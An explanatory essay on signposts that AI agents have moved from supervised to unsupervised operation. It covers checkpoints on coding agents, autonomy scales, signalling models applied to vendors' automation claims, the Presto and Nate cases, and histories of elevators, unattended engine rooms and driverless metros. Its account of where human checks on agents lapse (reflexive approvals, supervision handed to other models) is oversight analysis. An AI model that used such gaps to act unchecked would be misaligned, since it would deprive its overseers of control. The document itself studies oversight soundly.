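# Signposts that would mark AI agents moving from supervised to unsupervised operation

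## What it means for an agent to run unsupervised

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task by using software tools, which may let it run code, send messages, change a database or spend money. An agent is supervised when a person approves, reviews or watches its actions in time to stop or undo them. It runs unsupervised when nobody checks its actions before they take effect or watches them as they happen, though someone may still audit them later.

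It is hard to tell from outside whether an agent is running supervised or unsupervised, even for the company that supplies the model. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled almost a million individual actions that customers' agents took with the AI company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and estimated that 73% had a person involved in some way. The estimate could be too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes identified a person where there was none, or too low, because customers may have reviewed the results later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

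### Where a person can check the work

A company might use a coding agent to fix a fault in its online shop. The agent edits a file, runs a command to test the edit, proposes the change to the company's code, and releases the new version to customers.

A person can check this work at five points. The company can have the agent write a plan and block all edits until a developer accepts the plan. It can make the agent show a permission prompt, a request for a person to approve a single action, before each edit or command. A developer can watch the agent as it works and interrupt it. When the code is ready, the agent can open a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague usually reviews before merging it into the code. After the release, someone can audit the logs. An audit may find damage but comes too late to prevent it, so an agent that people only audit counts as unsupervised.

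These checks catch different problems. The colleague who reads the pull request sees the new code, but the test command may have read a file of passwords or deleted data, and the pull request would not show that. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said that they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The sample was not representative and the developers were describing their own habits, so the figure is a poor guide to how common this is, but it does show that a person can be strict about one check and lax about another.

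Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company published these figures while arguing for fewer prompts, and it concedes that most prompts are probably for harmless commands, which a careful reader would approve too. The 39% rejection rate, however, strongly suggests that people read the plans.

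When a team drops one check on an agent, it often relies more on another. In the 2026 autonomy study's Claude Code data, new users used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over a similar span of experience, users went from interrupting 5% of turns (each a stretch of work by the agent) to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though it acknowledges that experienced users may be setting harder tasks.

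Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift in *The Work Behind Delegation*, a close study of how developers supervise agents. They watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects, had each one diagram how they supervised, and then read developers' discussions on Reddit. Some developers put most of their effort into the plan, some turned repeated corrections into standing instructions, and some handed supervisory work to other agents. Handing supervision to other agents keeps a check in place but removes the person from it. Anthropic's auto mode does the same for permission prompts by having a second model review actions in place of the user.

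So if the shop's developers stop seeing prompts, a person may be checking later, a machine may be checking, or nobody may be.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by what they leave for the user to do. Autonomy, in their definition, is the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and each of their five levels takes its name from the user's role. With the shop's coding agent the levels would look like this:

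| Level and role | What happens | Observable change from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The developer plans the fix and calls on the agent for single pieces of it | (lowest level) |
| 2. Collaborator | Developer and agent share a plan and each do part of it; the developer can edit the agent's work or take over at any point | The agent works on its own parts while the developer does something else |
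| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the developer for knowledge and preferences | The developer sends comments and requests, and may have no way to take over directly |
| 4. Approver | The agent turns to the developer only when it fails, lacks a password or reaches a consequential step such as the release | Open questions give way to requests for a yes or a no |
| 5. Observer | The agent makes every decision; the developer can read the log and press an emergency off switch | Requests stop, and the developer has no channel for giving input |

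Scales of this kind are old. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five roles to grade the risk of companies' in-house agents, traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. But different scales use the same terms differently. In one scheme collected in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the AI is the "consultant" at level 2 and acts only when a person invokes it. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user is the consultant, at level 3, and the agent leads. Readers therefore need to know which scale a vendor is using to interpret its "level 3". People can struggle even with the scale in front of them. When Wu and colleagues piloted a question built on the five roles, participants found the options difficult and slow to interpret, and the team switched to a plain five-point scale.

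Level 5 also doesn't correspond exactly to unsupervised operation, because an observer can be an engineer who watches the log live, ready to shut the agent off, or one who opens the log a month later. The first is supervising and the second is auditing. A level 4 agent runs unchecked between approvals unless somebody happens to be watching. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI system, so an agent could have an approver at every consequential step without any human involvement.

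A single product can also span several levels. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, applied the scale to 30 widely used products and found that most did. They put ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, is at levels 1 to 3 while someone is configuring an agent, and at level 5 once a change in the data can trigger that agent automatically. The team relied on public documents and developers' replies and did not test the agents' behavior, so the index records what the products allow, not how customers run them. It makes more sense to ask whether people supervise a given kind of action, such as releasing new code to the shop, than whether they supervise "the agent".

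### Reading autonomy from the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried to rate agents' autonomy without running them. They read the orchestration code, the software that carries a language model's outputs to its tools and brings the results back, and scored five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. The impact attributes are the actions the agent can take and the environment it runs in. The oversight attributes are how tightly the developer has fixed the sequence of steps, whether the agent consults a person, and whether anyone can see what it is doing.

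Each score depends on particular settings. The test used AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. One parameter controls whether the agent seeks human input after every step ("always") or runs without any ("never"). Another determines whether code the agent writes runs inside a Docker container (an isolated environment) or directly on the machine.

Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications. They rated seven at the highest level of autonomy for human involvement and eight at the highest level for actions. All ten had logs. The raters' agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, but it was lower for observability (0.47) and actions (0.30). They disagreed partly because developers can add tools outside the framework, and because logs may help a developer but be useless to the customer.

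The method is cheap and safe, and it could cover thousands of open-source agents, but it detects only whether a checkpoint exists, not what people do there. Even the "always" setting lets an agent continue after a delay if the developer has configured an automatic reply, and under "never" a person may still be talking with one agent while others work out of sight. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click, and leave the question open.

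Feng and colleagues object that code inspection misses the interaction between user and agent, which is what their five roles describe. They propose an "assisted evaluation" in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a required score, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it passes. The agent's level is set by the least user involvement it needed to pass. This method includes the user, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that fails the solo round because it lacks skill from one that fails because its developer built it to stop and wait. A standby user in a test is also a poor stand-in for a developer responding to the fortieth prompt of the day.

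### Capability, permission and practice

Much confusion about autonomous agents comes from failing to distinguish between what an agent can do, what its owner permits it to do, and what people actually leave unchecked.

Tests measure what an agent can do. In early 2026 Anthropic compared its own records with an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand ran longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic concluded that users were giving the models less freedom than they could handle. That is plausible, but the size of the gap is unknown because METR's figure is the time a person would need, while Anthropic's is the actual elapsed time.

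Permission covers both which actions an agent can take without a prompt and what those actions can reach once they run. Anthropic's *permission modes*, the manual page for these settings in Claude Code, distinguishes the two. The shop's agent might hold the password for releasing code but need approval each time, or it might run without prompts in a sealed copy of the shop where it can do no harm. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) formally separates the two. In its scheme, an agent at level A2 may take a consequential action only after human approval or an equivalent outside confirmation, while an agent at A3 may take it alone within set limits. An agent can therefore run unsupervised without having much power. To borrow an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent that has only a calculator and runs unattended all day is highly autonomous and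 nearly harmless.

In practice, an agent can get less or more supervision than its permissions imply. A developer who approves every prompt by reflex isn't really supervising. Developers can also turn off prompts for file edits and still read every change before merging it, and Anthropic recommends that setting for people who prefer to review edits afterward. Whether an agent runs unsupervised therefore depends only on practice, which is also the hardest of the three to observe.

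### Signposts

Outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) defined a signpost as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption" in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army. They wanted signposts to be unambiguous and genuine, and preferably hard to fake. One of their examples was the assumption that the United States would remain the world's policeman. They argued that neither one United Nations intervention nor seven in a row would show that this role had ended. For AI agents, the assumption is that a person still stands between the agent and its effects.

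Pherson Associates' *IALEIA Webinar Indicators Presentation* (2012), a set of slides for intelligence analysts, has a stricter test: the observations, taken together, should be very unlikely unless the thing has happened. Little of the evidence about agents would pass. A looser definition is more useful, in which a signpost is an observable change that is more likely if supervision has really gone than if it has not. Its strength is the ratio of those two probabilities, and by Bayes' rule

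odds after = odds before × P(change | supervision gone) / P(change | supervision kept).

An act that few firms perform can be much better evidence that a firm has stopped supervising its agents than a claim that most firms make. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one firm in five has stopped, and that 90% of those firms and 60% of the others advertise "fully autonomous" agents. The firms that have stopped are 1.5 times as likely to advertise this way, so the advertisement raises the probability that a firm has stopped from 20% to about 27%. If 30% of the firms that have stopped perform some act, but only 3% of the others do, they are 10 times as likely to perform it, and the act raises the probability from 20% to about 71%.

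For older machines, one signpost is the removal of the attendant or safety driver. For AI agents, possible signposts are coding tools that stop asking for approval, falling rates of human intervention, code merged without human review, write access to live systems, payment by result, insurance that expressly covers agents' actions, job cuts that employers attribute to AI, and agents responsible for a whole job. Some of these may be costly signals, meaning they would be expensive for a firm whose agent still needs supervision.

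## Costly signals and cheap claims: Presto and Nate

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. Nate offered shoppers an app that bought things for them online. Both companies told investors that software did nearly all the work, but according to US authorities, unseen workers did most or all of it. Both cases predate most of today's AI agents, but agent vendors make the same claim, that no person has to step in.

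### Presto's drive-through orders

In September 2022, Presto began installing a version of its Presto Voice product that ran on its own technology. In five registration statements filed between October 2022 and May 2023, it claimed that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. It also told investors in January 2023 that the "non-intervention" rate was consistently above 95%.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, rejected both claims in a settled order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). Presto's software turned the customer's speech into text, but workers in the Philippines, India and elsewhere had to read the text and enter every order. A more advanced version, which Presto piloted from June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders.

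Presto arrived at the 95% figure by counting an order as free of intervention if the restaurant's own staff had not stepped in, so a worker abroad could type the whole order without affecting the rate. Presto later disclosed that, even by this definition, the average across restaurants using its own technology was 85%. Several executives had seen the problem. In October 2022 one warned colleagues not to quote customers an "automation rate", because the term implied that nobody was supervising. Three months later another objected that Presto was advertising its accuracy to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work".

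Presto corrected its claims in stages after learning of the SEC's investigation. Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?* reported that in August 2023 the company still claimed to take over 95% of orders "without any human intervention". In November it disclosed that more than 70% of orders needed a human agent. In December it explained that this figure covered only the few restaurants piloting the better version, and that people handled 100% of orders at most of the others.

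Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC ordered it not to break the same rules again. Perera (2025) noted in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* that the settlement was non-monetary; the SEC had taken the company's poor finances and cooperation into account. By then Presto's lender had foreclosed, and a group led by a former investor had won the assets at auction, according to the trade publication Restaurant Business.

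Presto Phoenix, the private company that succeeded Presto Automation, still sells the system. Customer Experience Dive reported that it was expanding a pilot with Dairy Queen to at least 25 franchisees and hopes to reach substantially all of the chain's 3,000 US and Canadian drive-throughs. Presto Automation had also announced a "Pure AI" version that, according to Verdict Foodservice, attempts orders without remote workers and passes the ones it can't handle to restaurant staff. It may well work that way, since speech systems have improved a great deal. But Presto Phoenix's chief executive told Restaurant Business that accuracy had risen and declined to give a number.

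### Nate's shopping app

Nate's app promised to complete a purchase on any shopping site with a single tap. In February 2020 an employee of a prospective investor asked the founder, Albert Saniger, how often "a human needs to get involved". He answered that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites most important to Nate's target customers.

In a civil complaint, the SEC (2025) alleges that people, including contract workers overseas, were then completing virtually all orders by hand. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". From that autumn, Nate automated a significant portion of orders with "bots", but these worked only on websites they had been specifically trained on.

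The investor's employee had tried the app, and the purchase had gone through. According to the SEC, Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors so that workers could complete those people's orders promptly. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, announcing criminal charges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, adds that he restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate, saying the data was a trade secret.

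Nate had raised over $42 million by June 2022, when a news article cast doubt on its AI. The company failed to complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023, and investors lost almost everything they had put in.

No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. Saniger pleaded not guilty and was free on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the civil and criminal cases were both still at an early stage in June 2026, with a status conference in the criminal case set for November 5, 2026. The firm considers this the first case about a company's AI claims to head toward trial instead of a settlement, so a verdict would help define how far liability for such claims extends.

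### Why some signals separate firms

Investors in Presto and Nate couldn't see who was doing the work, so they had to judge from what the firms said and did. The economist Michael Spence modelled a similar problem in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where employers can't see how productive applicants are but can see their education.

In a simple version, some applicants produce 1 and others produce 2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones only ½, perhaps because they find studying easier. Reaching *y* raises anyone's pay by 1. It costs the less productive applicants *y*, so they don't bother if *y* is above 1. It costs the more productive ones *y*/2, so it is worthwhile for them if *y* is below 2. If employers set *y* between 1 and 2, education sorts the applicants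 perfectly, even though in this model it doesn't make them more productive.

The sorting depends on the difference in cost. If education cost both groups the same, either both would find it worthwhile or neither would. For a vendor of AI agents, an act separates firms when

cost if the agent runs unsupervised < value of being believed < cost if it still needs people.

An act that meets this condition is a costly signal. A cheap claim, which is about as easy to make when it is false as when it is true, can't meet it. Nate could say its app bought things "without human intervention" as easily as a firm whose app really did.

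The law can penalize false claims without burdening true ones. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen cases over false or exaggerated AI claims brought since 2024 by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, with the thirteenth in May 2026. Seven of the last eight concerned marketing to other businesses, which are the main buyers of agents. The penalties vary widely. Presto paid no fine, although it received about $59 million from two securities offerings while it was making misleading statements. Two investment advisers that had exaggerated their use of AI paid $225,000 and $175,000, while a court sentenced the former head of the advertising firm Kubient to a year and a day in prison, as Quinn Emanuel recounts. The risk of punishment makes a specific figure in a securities filing somewhat better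 evidence than a slogan, but it may not deter a firm that expects to escape punishment or to run out of money first.

### When cheap talk still informs

Free statements can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't and sends a free message, after which the receiver chooses an action. Economists call this cheap talk. How much it can convey depends on how closely the two sides' interests match.

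In their best-known example, the truth is a number equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to the truth, and the sender wants the action to be higher by a fixed amount, *b*. If *b* is zero, the sender can report the number and the receiver can believe it. As *b* grows, the messages the receiver can believe become vaguer, and once *b* reaches ¼ they convey no information.

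Suppose the number is the share of a job that an agent can do alone, and the vendor wants the customer to rely on it for 0.1 more than that. The customer can't trust an exact figure, because the vendor would inflate it, but can trust the vendor to say whether the share is "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). A customer who hears "low" relies on the agent for 0.15 of the job, and one who hears "high" relies on it for 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the agent can do exactly 0.3, the vendor wants the customer to rely on it for 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so the vendor has no reason to prefer either message. Vendors with weaker agents do better to say "low", because "high" would lead customers to rely on the agent far more than even the vendor wants.

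A vendor that loses nothing when a customer relies too much on its agent wants the customer to believe the highest number possible, so the customer learns nothing from its claim. Colleagues trying to get a product to work have much closer interests, which is why the internal messages at Presto and Nate ("NONE of the work", "essentially zero") were so much more informative than the statements to investors, though both were equally easy to make. An admission that hurts the sender also deserves more weight than a boast, although Presto's disclosure of the 70% figure still left out the restaurants where people entered everything.

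### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, as in the earlier made-up example, that 90% of vendors whose agents run unsupervised advertise that they do, and 60% of the other vendors make the same claim. This time, the outsider starts with a 30% belief that a vendor's agents run unsupervised. Suppose also that 50% of vendors with unsupervised agents, and 5% of the others, offer a binding guarantee to pay the customer whenever a person has had to step in.

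The press claim multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the guarantee multiplies them by 10. Silence is evidence too:

| What the outsider observes | If unsupervised | If not | Belief afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press claim | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| No press claim | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Binding guarantee | 50% | 5% | 81% |
| No guarantee | 50% | 95% | 18% |

In this example the press claim moves the belief by 9 points, while its absence moves it by 20, because most vendors make the claim and one that doesn't probably has a reason. Nearly every vendor that offers a guarantee will also advertise it, so the press claim adds almost nothing to the guarantee. Multiplying the two ratios to conclude that a vendor with both is more than 81% likely to be running its agent unsupervised would therefore be a mistake.

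A guarantee that orders will be correct covers only results, so a vendor can meet it with hidden workers. One Presto executive wrote that accuracy "can even get to 95% or more with humans". Such a guarantee is evidence about supervision only if the price is too low to pay for those workers.

### Five tests

The Presto and Nate cases, together with the two models, suggest five questions to ask about any supposed signpost. The right-hand column applies them to Presto's "non-intervention" rate and Nate's success rate of 93% to 97%, assuming the SEC's allegations about Nate are true.

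| Test | Why it matters | Presto and Nate |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses money if the claim is false? | A signal separates firms only if it costs the weaker ones more | Investors bore the losses at Nate; Presto paid no fine |
| Who measures? | A firm that wants a high number has reason to produce one | Both firms reported their own rates; some of Presto's came from a supplier, unverified |
| Can outsiders check? | Without a check, a false claim may never cost anything | Customers could not see Presto's order takers; a test purchase on Nate went through |
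| Can the firm change the definition? | A firm can make a claim true by redefining its terms | Presto left out workers abroad; Nate left out card failures and items out of stock |
| Is the step hard to reverse? | A firm can briefly afford a step that it could not sustain | Neither gave anything up; both kept the people who did the work |

Trying a product is a weak check, because a successful purchase looks the same whether software or a contractor made it. An outsider needs evidence of the process, such as access logs or the vendor's spending on contract labour.

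An act can pass one test and still be poor evidence because it fails another. If Presto had backed its "non-intervention" rate with a cash guarantee, it would have put real money at risk, but workers abroad could have typed every order without triggering a payout. The guarantee sold with Fin, a customer-service agent, could have the same weakness, depending largely on who decides what counts as a success. Layoffs are expensive to reverse, but an employer risks little by saying that AI caused them.

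Even an act that passes all five tests shows only what the firm believes. Spence's applicants know how productive they are, but a vendor may not know how much human help its agent needs. Before September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on another company's technology, and the SEC found that Presto lacked a detailed understanding of how much human help that technology needed. A firm in that position could offer a generous guarantee in good faith and be wrong about what its agent can do unsupervised.

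### Can rich firms buy the signal?

Even if a large AI company can afford a guarantee whether or not its agent works, the guarantee still separates firms because it costs more when the agent is weaker. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a vendor handles 100,000 orders a year and pays $10 for each one that a person has to touch. The guarantee costs $10,000 if people touch 1% of orders and $700,000 if they touch 70%. If it brings in $300,000 of extra profit, the vendor with the weaker agent loses $400,000 by offering it.

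The objection is much stronger when being believed is worth more than those customers' business. Nate raised over $42 million, 60 times the $700,000 in this example, from investors who thought its app was automated. A founder who expected to raise that much might willingly pay out on a guarantee for a year or two. If enough rich or heavily funded vendors did this that 25% of vendors with supervised agents offered the guarantee, rather than 5%, the guarantee would raise the outsider's belief from 30% to only 46%, rather than 81%.

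So the size of a guarantee means little unless compared with what the vendor stands to gain. A cap on payouts makes the guarantee weaker evidence, because it limits the losses of the vendors whose agents fail most often. A guarantee that has lasted through years of growth is better evidence than one announced last month, because a weak vendor's losses grow with order volume. At 10 million orders a year, the weaker vendor in the example would owe $70 million annually, which few investors would fund for long.

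A company close to collapse can also fake the signal by promising payments it will never make. Nate returned nothing to its shareholders when it dissolved, and a customer with a guarantee from it might not have collected much either.

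## Elevators, ship engine rooms and metro trains without attendants

Elevator operators, engineers on night watch and some metro drivers were actually removed, unlike the people Presto and Nate claimed to have removed, who were still doing the work. Their history shows how long an attendant can stay with a capable machine, and who or what takes over the attendant's duties afterward.

### Elevators

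Early elevator operators brought the car level with each floor by hand and worked the doors. The driverless elevator arrived in 1900 and people hated it, according to the radio reporter Steve Henn (2015) in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*. Passengers stepped in, saw nobody at the controls and stepped out again to look for the operator. Henn says the public took more than 50 years to become comfortable with it.

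Fear explains only part of that wait, because the early machines couldn't do the whole job. Lee Gray, in *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series for the trade magazine Elevator World, counts eight steps that a passenger had to perform, including opening and closing the doors at both ends of the trip. The car answered one call at a time and could stop level with the floor only at fairly low speeds, so it couldn't have handled the morning rush in an office tower. One inventor had designed his 1895 controls for "unskilled persons" and thought them especially suitable for private houses, according to an earlier part of the series.

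In 1925 three engineers at the manufacturer Otis applied for patents on an improved elevator control system that stored every call, picked up everyone traveling in the same direction and sent only one car to each call. One version had no operator. Another kept an operator to press the floor buttons and work the doors, and included a panel of extra switches. Elevator World takes the panel as a sign that the inventors were reluctant to remove operators from elevators in large buildings. Otis began promoting the system in 1926. The following year an Otis employee told building owners that two elevators running day and night needed four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year in total. Owners of busy buildings could also choose "dual control", with an operator for the rush hours and push buttons at other times, so a single car could switch between supervised and unsupervised operation several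 times a day.

The law doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to running elevators without attendants. New York City's 1938 building code already defined the "self-service elevator", and a municipal code on eCode360 requires a competent operator in every passenger elevator except fully automatic push-button ones.

Automatic elevators were still rare in September 1945, when 15,000 elevator operators, doormen, porters and maintenance workers went on strike in New York's commercial buildings. Freeman (2021), in *Working Class New York*, describes more than 1.5 million workers milling around the streets or staying home for a week, which cost the economy an estimated $100 million. (Henn describes the $100 million as lost taxes, but Freeman puts the fall in federal tax collections at $8 million a day.) An arbitrator eventually gave the strikers favorable terms. Building owners then demanded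 a change, according to Henn. The strike gave them a motive, but Otis had already been selling elevators without operators for almost twenty years, and a version suited to busy offices did not arrive for another five.

*The Evolution of Elevators* dates the first operatorless elevator to 1950, in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas. Stephen Nichols, who wrote it and works for Otis, must mean the first in a large office building, since smaller buildings had used self-service elevators for decades. A New Orleans office building opened with four operatorless elevators that October. When one car left the ground floor, another came down from the top to replace it, according to the Southeastern Architectural Archive's *NEW* (2011). Time's *Goods & Services* reported Otis's claim that its new system made self-service practical in busy office buildings for the first time and cost only 2½% more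 to install than operator-run cars. If Otis was right, the technology for offices dates from about 1950, and much of Henn's 50-year delay was spent waiting for better engineering.

Even then, many operators stayed. In 1954 *The New Yorker*, quoted in Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*, observed that most elevators going into big new buildings were automatic, but that operators would run them until tenants were "brave enough to do their own button pushing". A passenger who saw an operator at work would have had no reason to think the elevator could run without one.

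An elevator could also have no attendant on board and still be run by a person. Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at Otis, thought that elevators without operators were "not practical in office buildings" with heavy traffic. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes the alternative for which he applied for a patent in May 1950. An operator at a console, preferably on the ground floor, would watch each car on closed-circuit television, ask the passengers where they were going and press the button for them. Shirley wanted to free up the space that the operator took up in the car, but a human would still have handled every trip, much as at Presto's drive-through.

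Manufacturers replaced the operator partly with equipment. Passengers got a red stop button, an alarm bell and a telephone or speaker that connected them to an engineer. Westinghouse's "Phantom Voice" tape recordings told them to press a floor button or let go of the door, and explained how to release the stop button if they had pressed it by mistake. Legislators later added requirements. *A Bill for an Act Relating to Automatic Elevators* (1974), a Hawaii law, required a key switch for firefighters in buildings of more than five floors.

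Operators had also done work unrelated to moving the car. In the New York Supreme Court case *Katz 737 Corp. v. Weaver* (1957), a landlord wanted to automate two elevators in a luxury building on Park Avenue. The rent administrator agreed on condition that the landlord keep an extra attendant in the lobby. The judge upheld the condition, reasoning that a single doorman would otherwise have to take over all the operators' former duties, which included guarding the lobby, screening visitors, sorting mail and helping elderly or infirm tenants.

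The number of operators employed shows the change most clearly. New York had 35,000 elevator operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, according to a union president quoted in Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*. The Empire State Building was about to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators and expected to recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 of its 100 operators. That is roughly $6,000 a year for each operator dismissed, six times the figure Otis had used in 1927. Consumer prices had less than doubled since then, so the incentive to automate had grown a great deal.

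Automation rarely eliminates an entire occupation. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. Others disappeared because people no longer wanted the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because a different technology replaced it, as with telegraph operators. Automation can also take over most of a job without reducing employment. In the 19th century, machines eliminated 98% of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose because lower prices greatly increased demand for cloth. The disappearance of an occupation could therefore be a very late sign that a machine runs unsupervised.

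### Ship engine rooms

Engineers on merchant ships used to stand watch in the engine room around the clock. On most modern ships they work there by day and leave it empty at night, which is why the rules call it a "periodically unattended machinery space". Before leaving, the engineer on duty typically inspects the machinery, checks the alarms and tells the bridge, then stays on call in a cabin until morning.

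Suppose a pump supplying oil to the main engine fails at three in the morning. A standby pump starts automatically, and an alarm sounds in the duty engineer's cabin. If the engineer doesn't respond within a set time, the system sounds an alarm for the other engineers. A separate safety system shuts down the engine if the fault is serious enough to endanger it. The officer on the bridge can control the ship's speed and thrust from there and gets a warning of any fault that needs attention.

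The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) requires these arrangements, along with alarms for flooding and fire. Marine Insight's *What are the Essential Requirements for Unattended Machinery Space (UMS) Ship?* lists places where a ship must be able to detect a fire, including the boiler's air supply casing and the scavenge space, through which air enters the engine's cylinders. The UK government's *Regulation 7 Detection and Alarm* requires a fixed fire detection system both in engine rooms that are unattended part of the time and in those where automatic controls replace a continuous watch. Most of this equipment detects what an engineer would have noticed by looking, listening and smelling.

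Ships were sailing with unattended engine rooms in the 1960s, well before the rules for them became binding. *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971), from IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, advised that a fire alarm should be audible on the bridge and to a responsible engineer, and should run on emergency power if the main supply failed. The binding SOLAS requirements took effect only on September 1, 1984, according to a U.S. Coast Guard circular. In the same circular, the Coast Guard conceded that its earlier guidance dealt mainly with steam plants and was inadequate for many ships then in use. Owners gave up the night watch ship by ship as they built new vessels or refitted old ones, so no single year marks its end.

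Before any ship can run with its engine room empty, SOLAS requires documentary evidence that it is fit to do so. This evidence usually comes from a classification society, a private body that inspects ships against technical rules. Before the society adds a notation to the ship's record, such as UMS at Lloyd's Register or E0 at the Norwegian society DNV, surveyors test the alarms, controls and automatic shutdowns, often by simulating faults. The 1971 recommendation called for testing the fire detectors with simulated smoke or flames while the engine and ventilation ran under varying conditions. Surveyors return at regular intervals, and if an essential alarm has failed, the owner may have to put engineers back on watch until it is repaired.

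A class notation does well on most of the tests that Presto's "non-intervention" rate failed. Someone other than the owner measures, outsiders can look up the result, and the owner can't change the definition. Its main weakness is that the owner pays the classification society, which may not want to lose a customer. It also records only what the ship is allowed to do. A captain may want engineers at the controls in a crowded channel, and an owner can keep a night watch on a ship that doesn't need one. An investigator would need the duty roster and the logs to find out whether anyone was in the engine room on a given night.

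The engineer on call is also a weaker safeguard if the alarms are poor. Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards* reports on proposals to reduce the number of alarms and prioritize the dangerous ones. Experts have blamed "alarm fatigue" and incidents on the volume of alerts on ships' bridges. An engineer woken by four false alarms in a night may pay less attention to the fifth, much as a developer may with repeated permission prompts.

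### Metro trains

Metro operators describe automation with a graded scale. The International Association of Public Transport (UITP) defined the scale and an international standard later adopted it, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Future issues and challenges*. UITP's *Automated metros* explains that the grades depend on which basic functions of running a train staff handle and which the system handles.

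| Grade of automation | What staff do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | The driver runs the train by sight | A tram in street traffic |
| GoA1 | The driver runs the train, with automatic protection against speeding or passing a stop signal | Many older metro lines |
| GoA2 | The driver starts the train, works the doors and deals with problems; the system drives between stations | London's Victoria line |
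| GoA3 | An attendant on board works the doors and handles emergencies, but nobody drives | London's Docklands Light Railway |
| GoA4 | The train can run with no staff on board | Kobe's Port Liner, Lille's metro |

The Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that accelerated, slowed and stopped at stations automatically. An operator in the cab closed the doors and pressed two buttons to start the train. The Port Liner in Kobe, Japan, opened without drivers 13 years later, in 1981, and the first line of the Lille metro in France followed in 1983. The Victoria line still has operators, 58 years after it opened.

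Driving was the easier part of the job to automate. The person in the cab could also see someone fall onto the track, notice a coat caught in a door and lead passengers out of a tunnel. Kobe and Lille replaced much of this by building walls along the platforms, with doors that open only when a train has stopped behind them, which keeps people off the track. Control room staff follow the trains on screens, talk to passengers over an intercom, stop trains and send colleagues to breakdowns. Vancouver's SkyTrain, which opened in 1985, has run without platform doors, using sensors that detect a person or object on the track.

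Kobe and Lille had the advantage of building from scratch. An old line can convert, but its operator has to alter trains, signals and stations while passengers are using them. Paris did this with Line 1, which dates from 1900 and had run for decades with automatic driving and a driver in the cab. According to slides from the Florence School of Regulation (2016), the conversion raised capacity by 30%, and an automated line can add trains instantly when a concert ends, for example. The slides present the case for automation, so the capacity figure may be too high. But the extra trains are interesting as evidence of unsupervised operation, because a line that needs a driver for every train can do this only if it has spare drivers waiting.

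Most metro lines have not made the change. Some three decades after Kobe, International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* counted 53 fully automated lines in 36 cities, which made up 6% of the world's metro infrastructure. A map in UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) showed such lines in 42 cities at the end of 2018.

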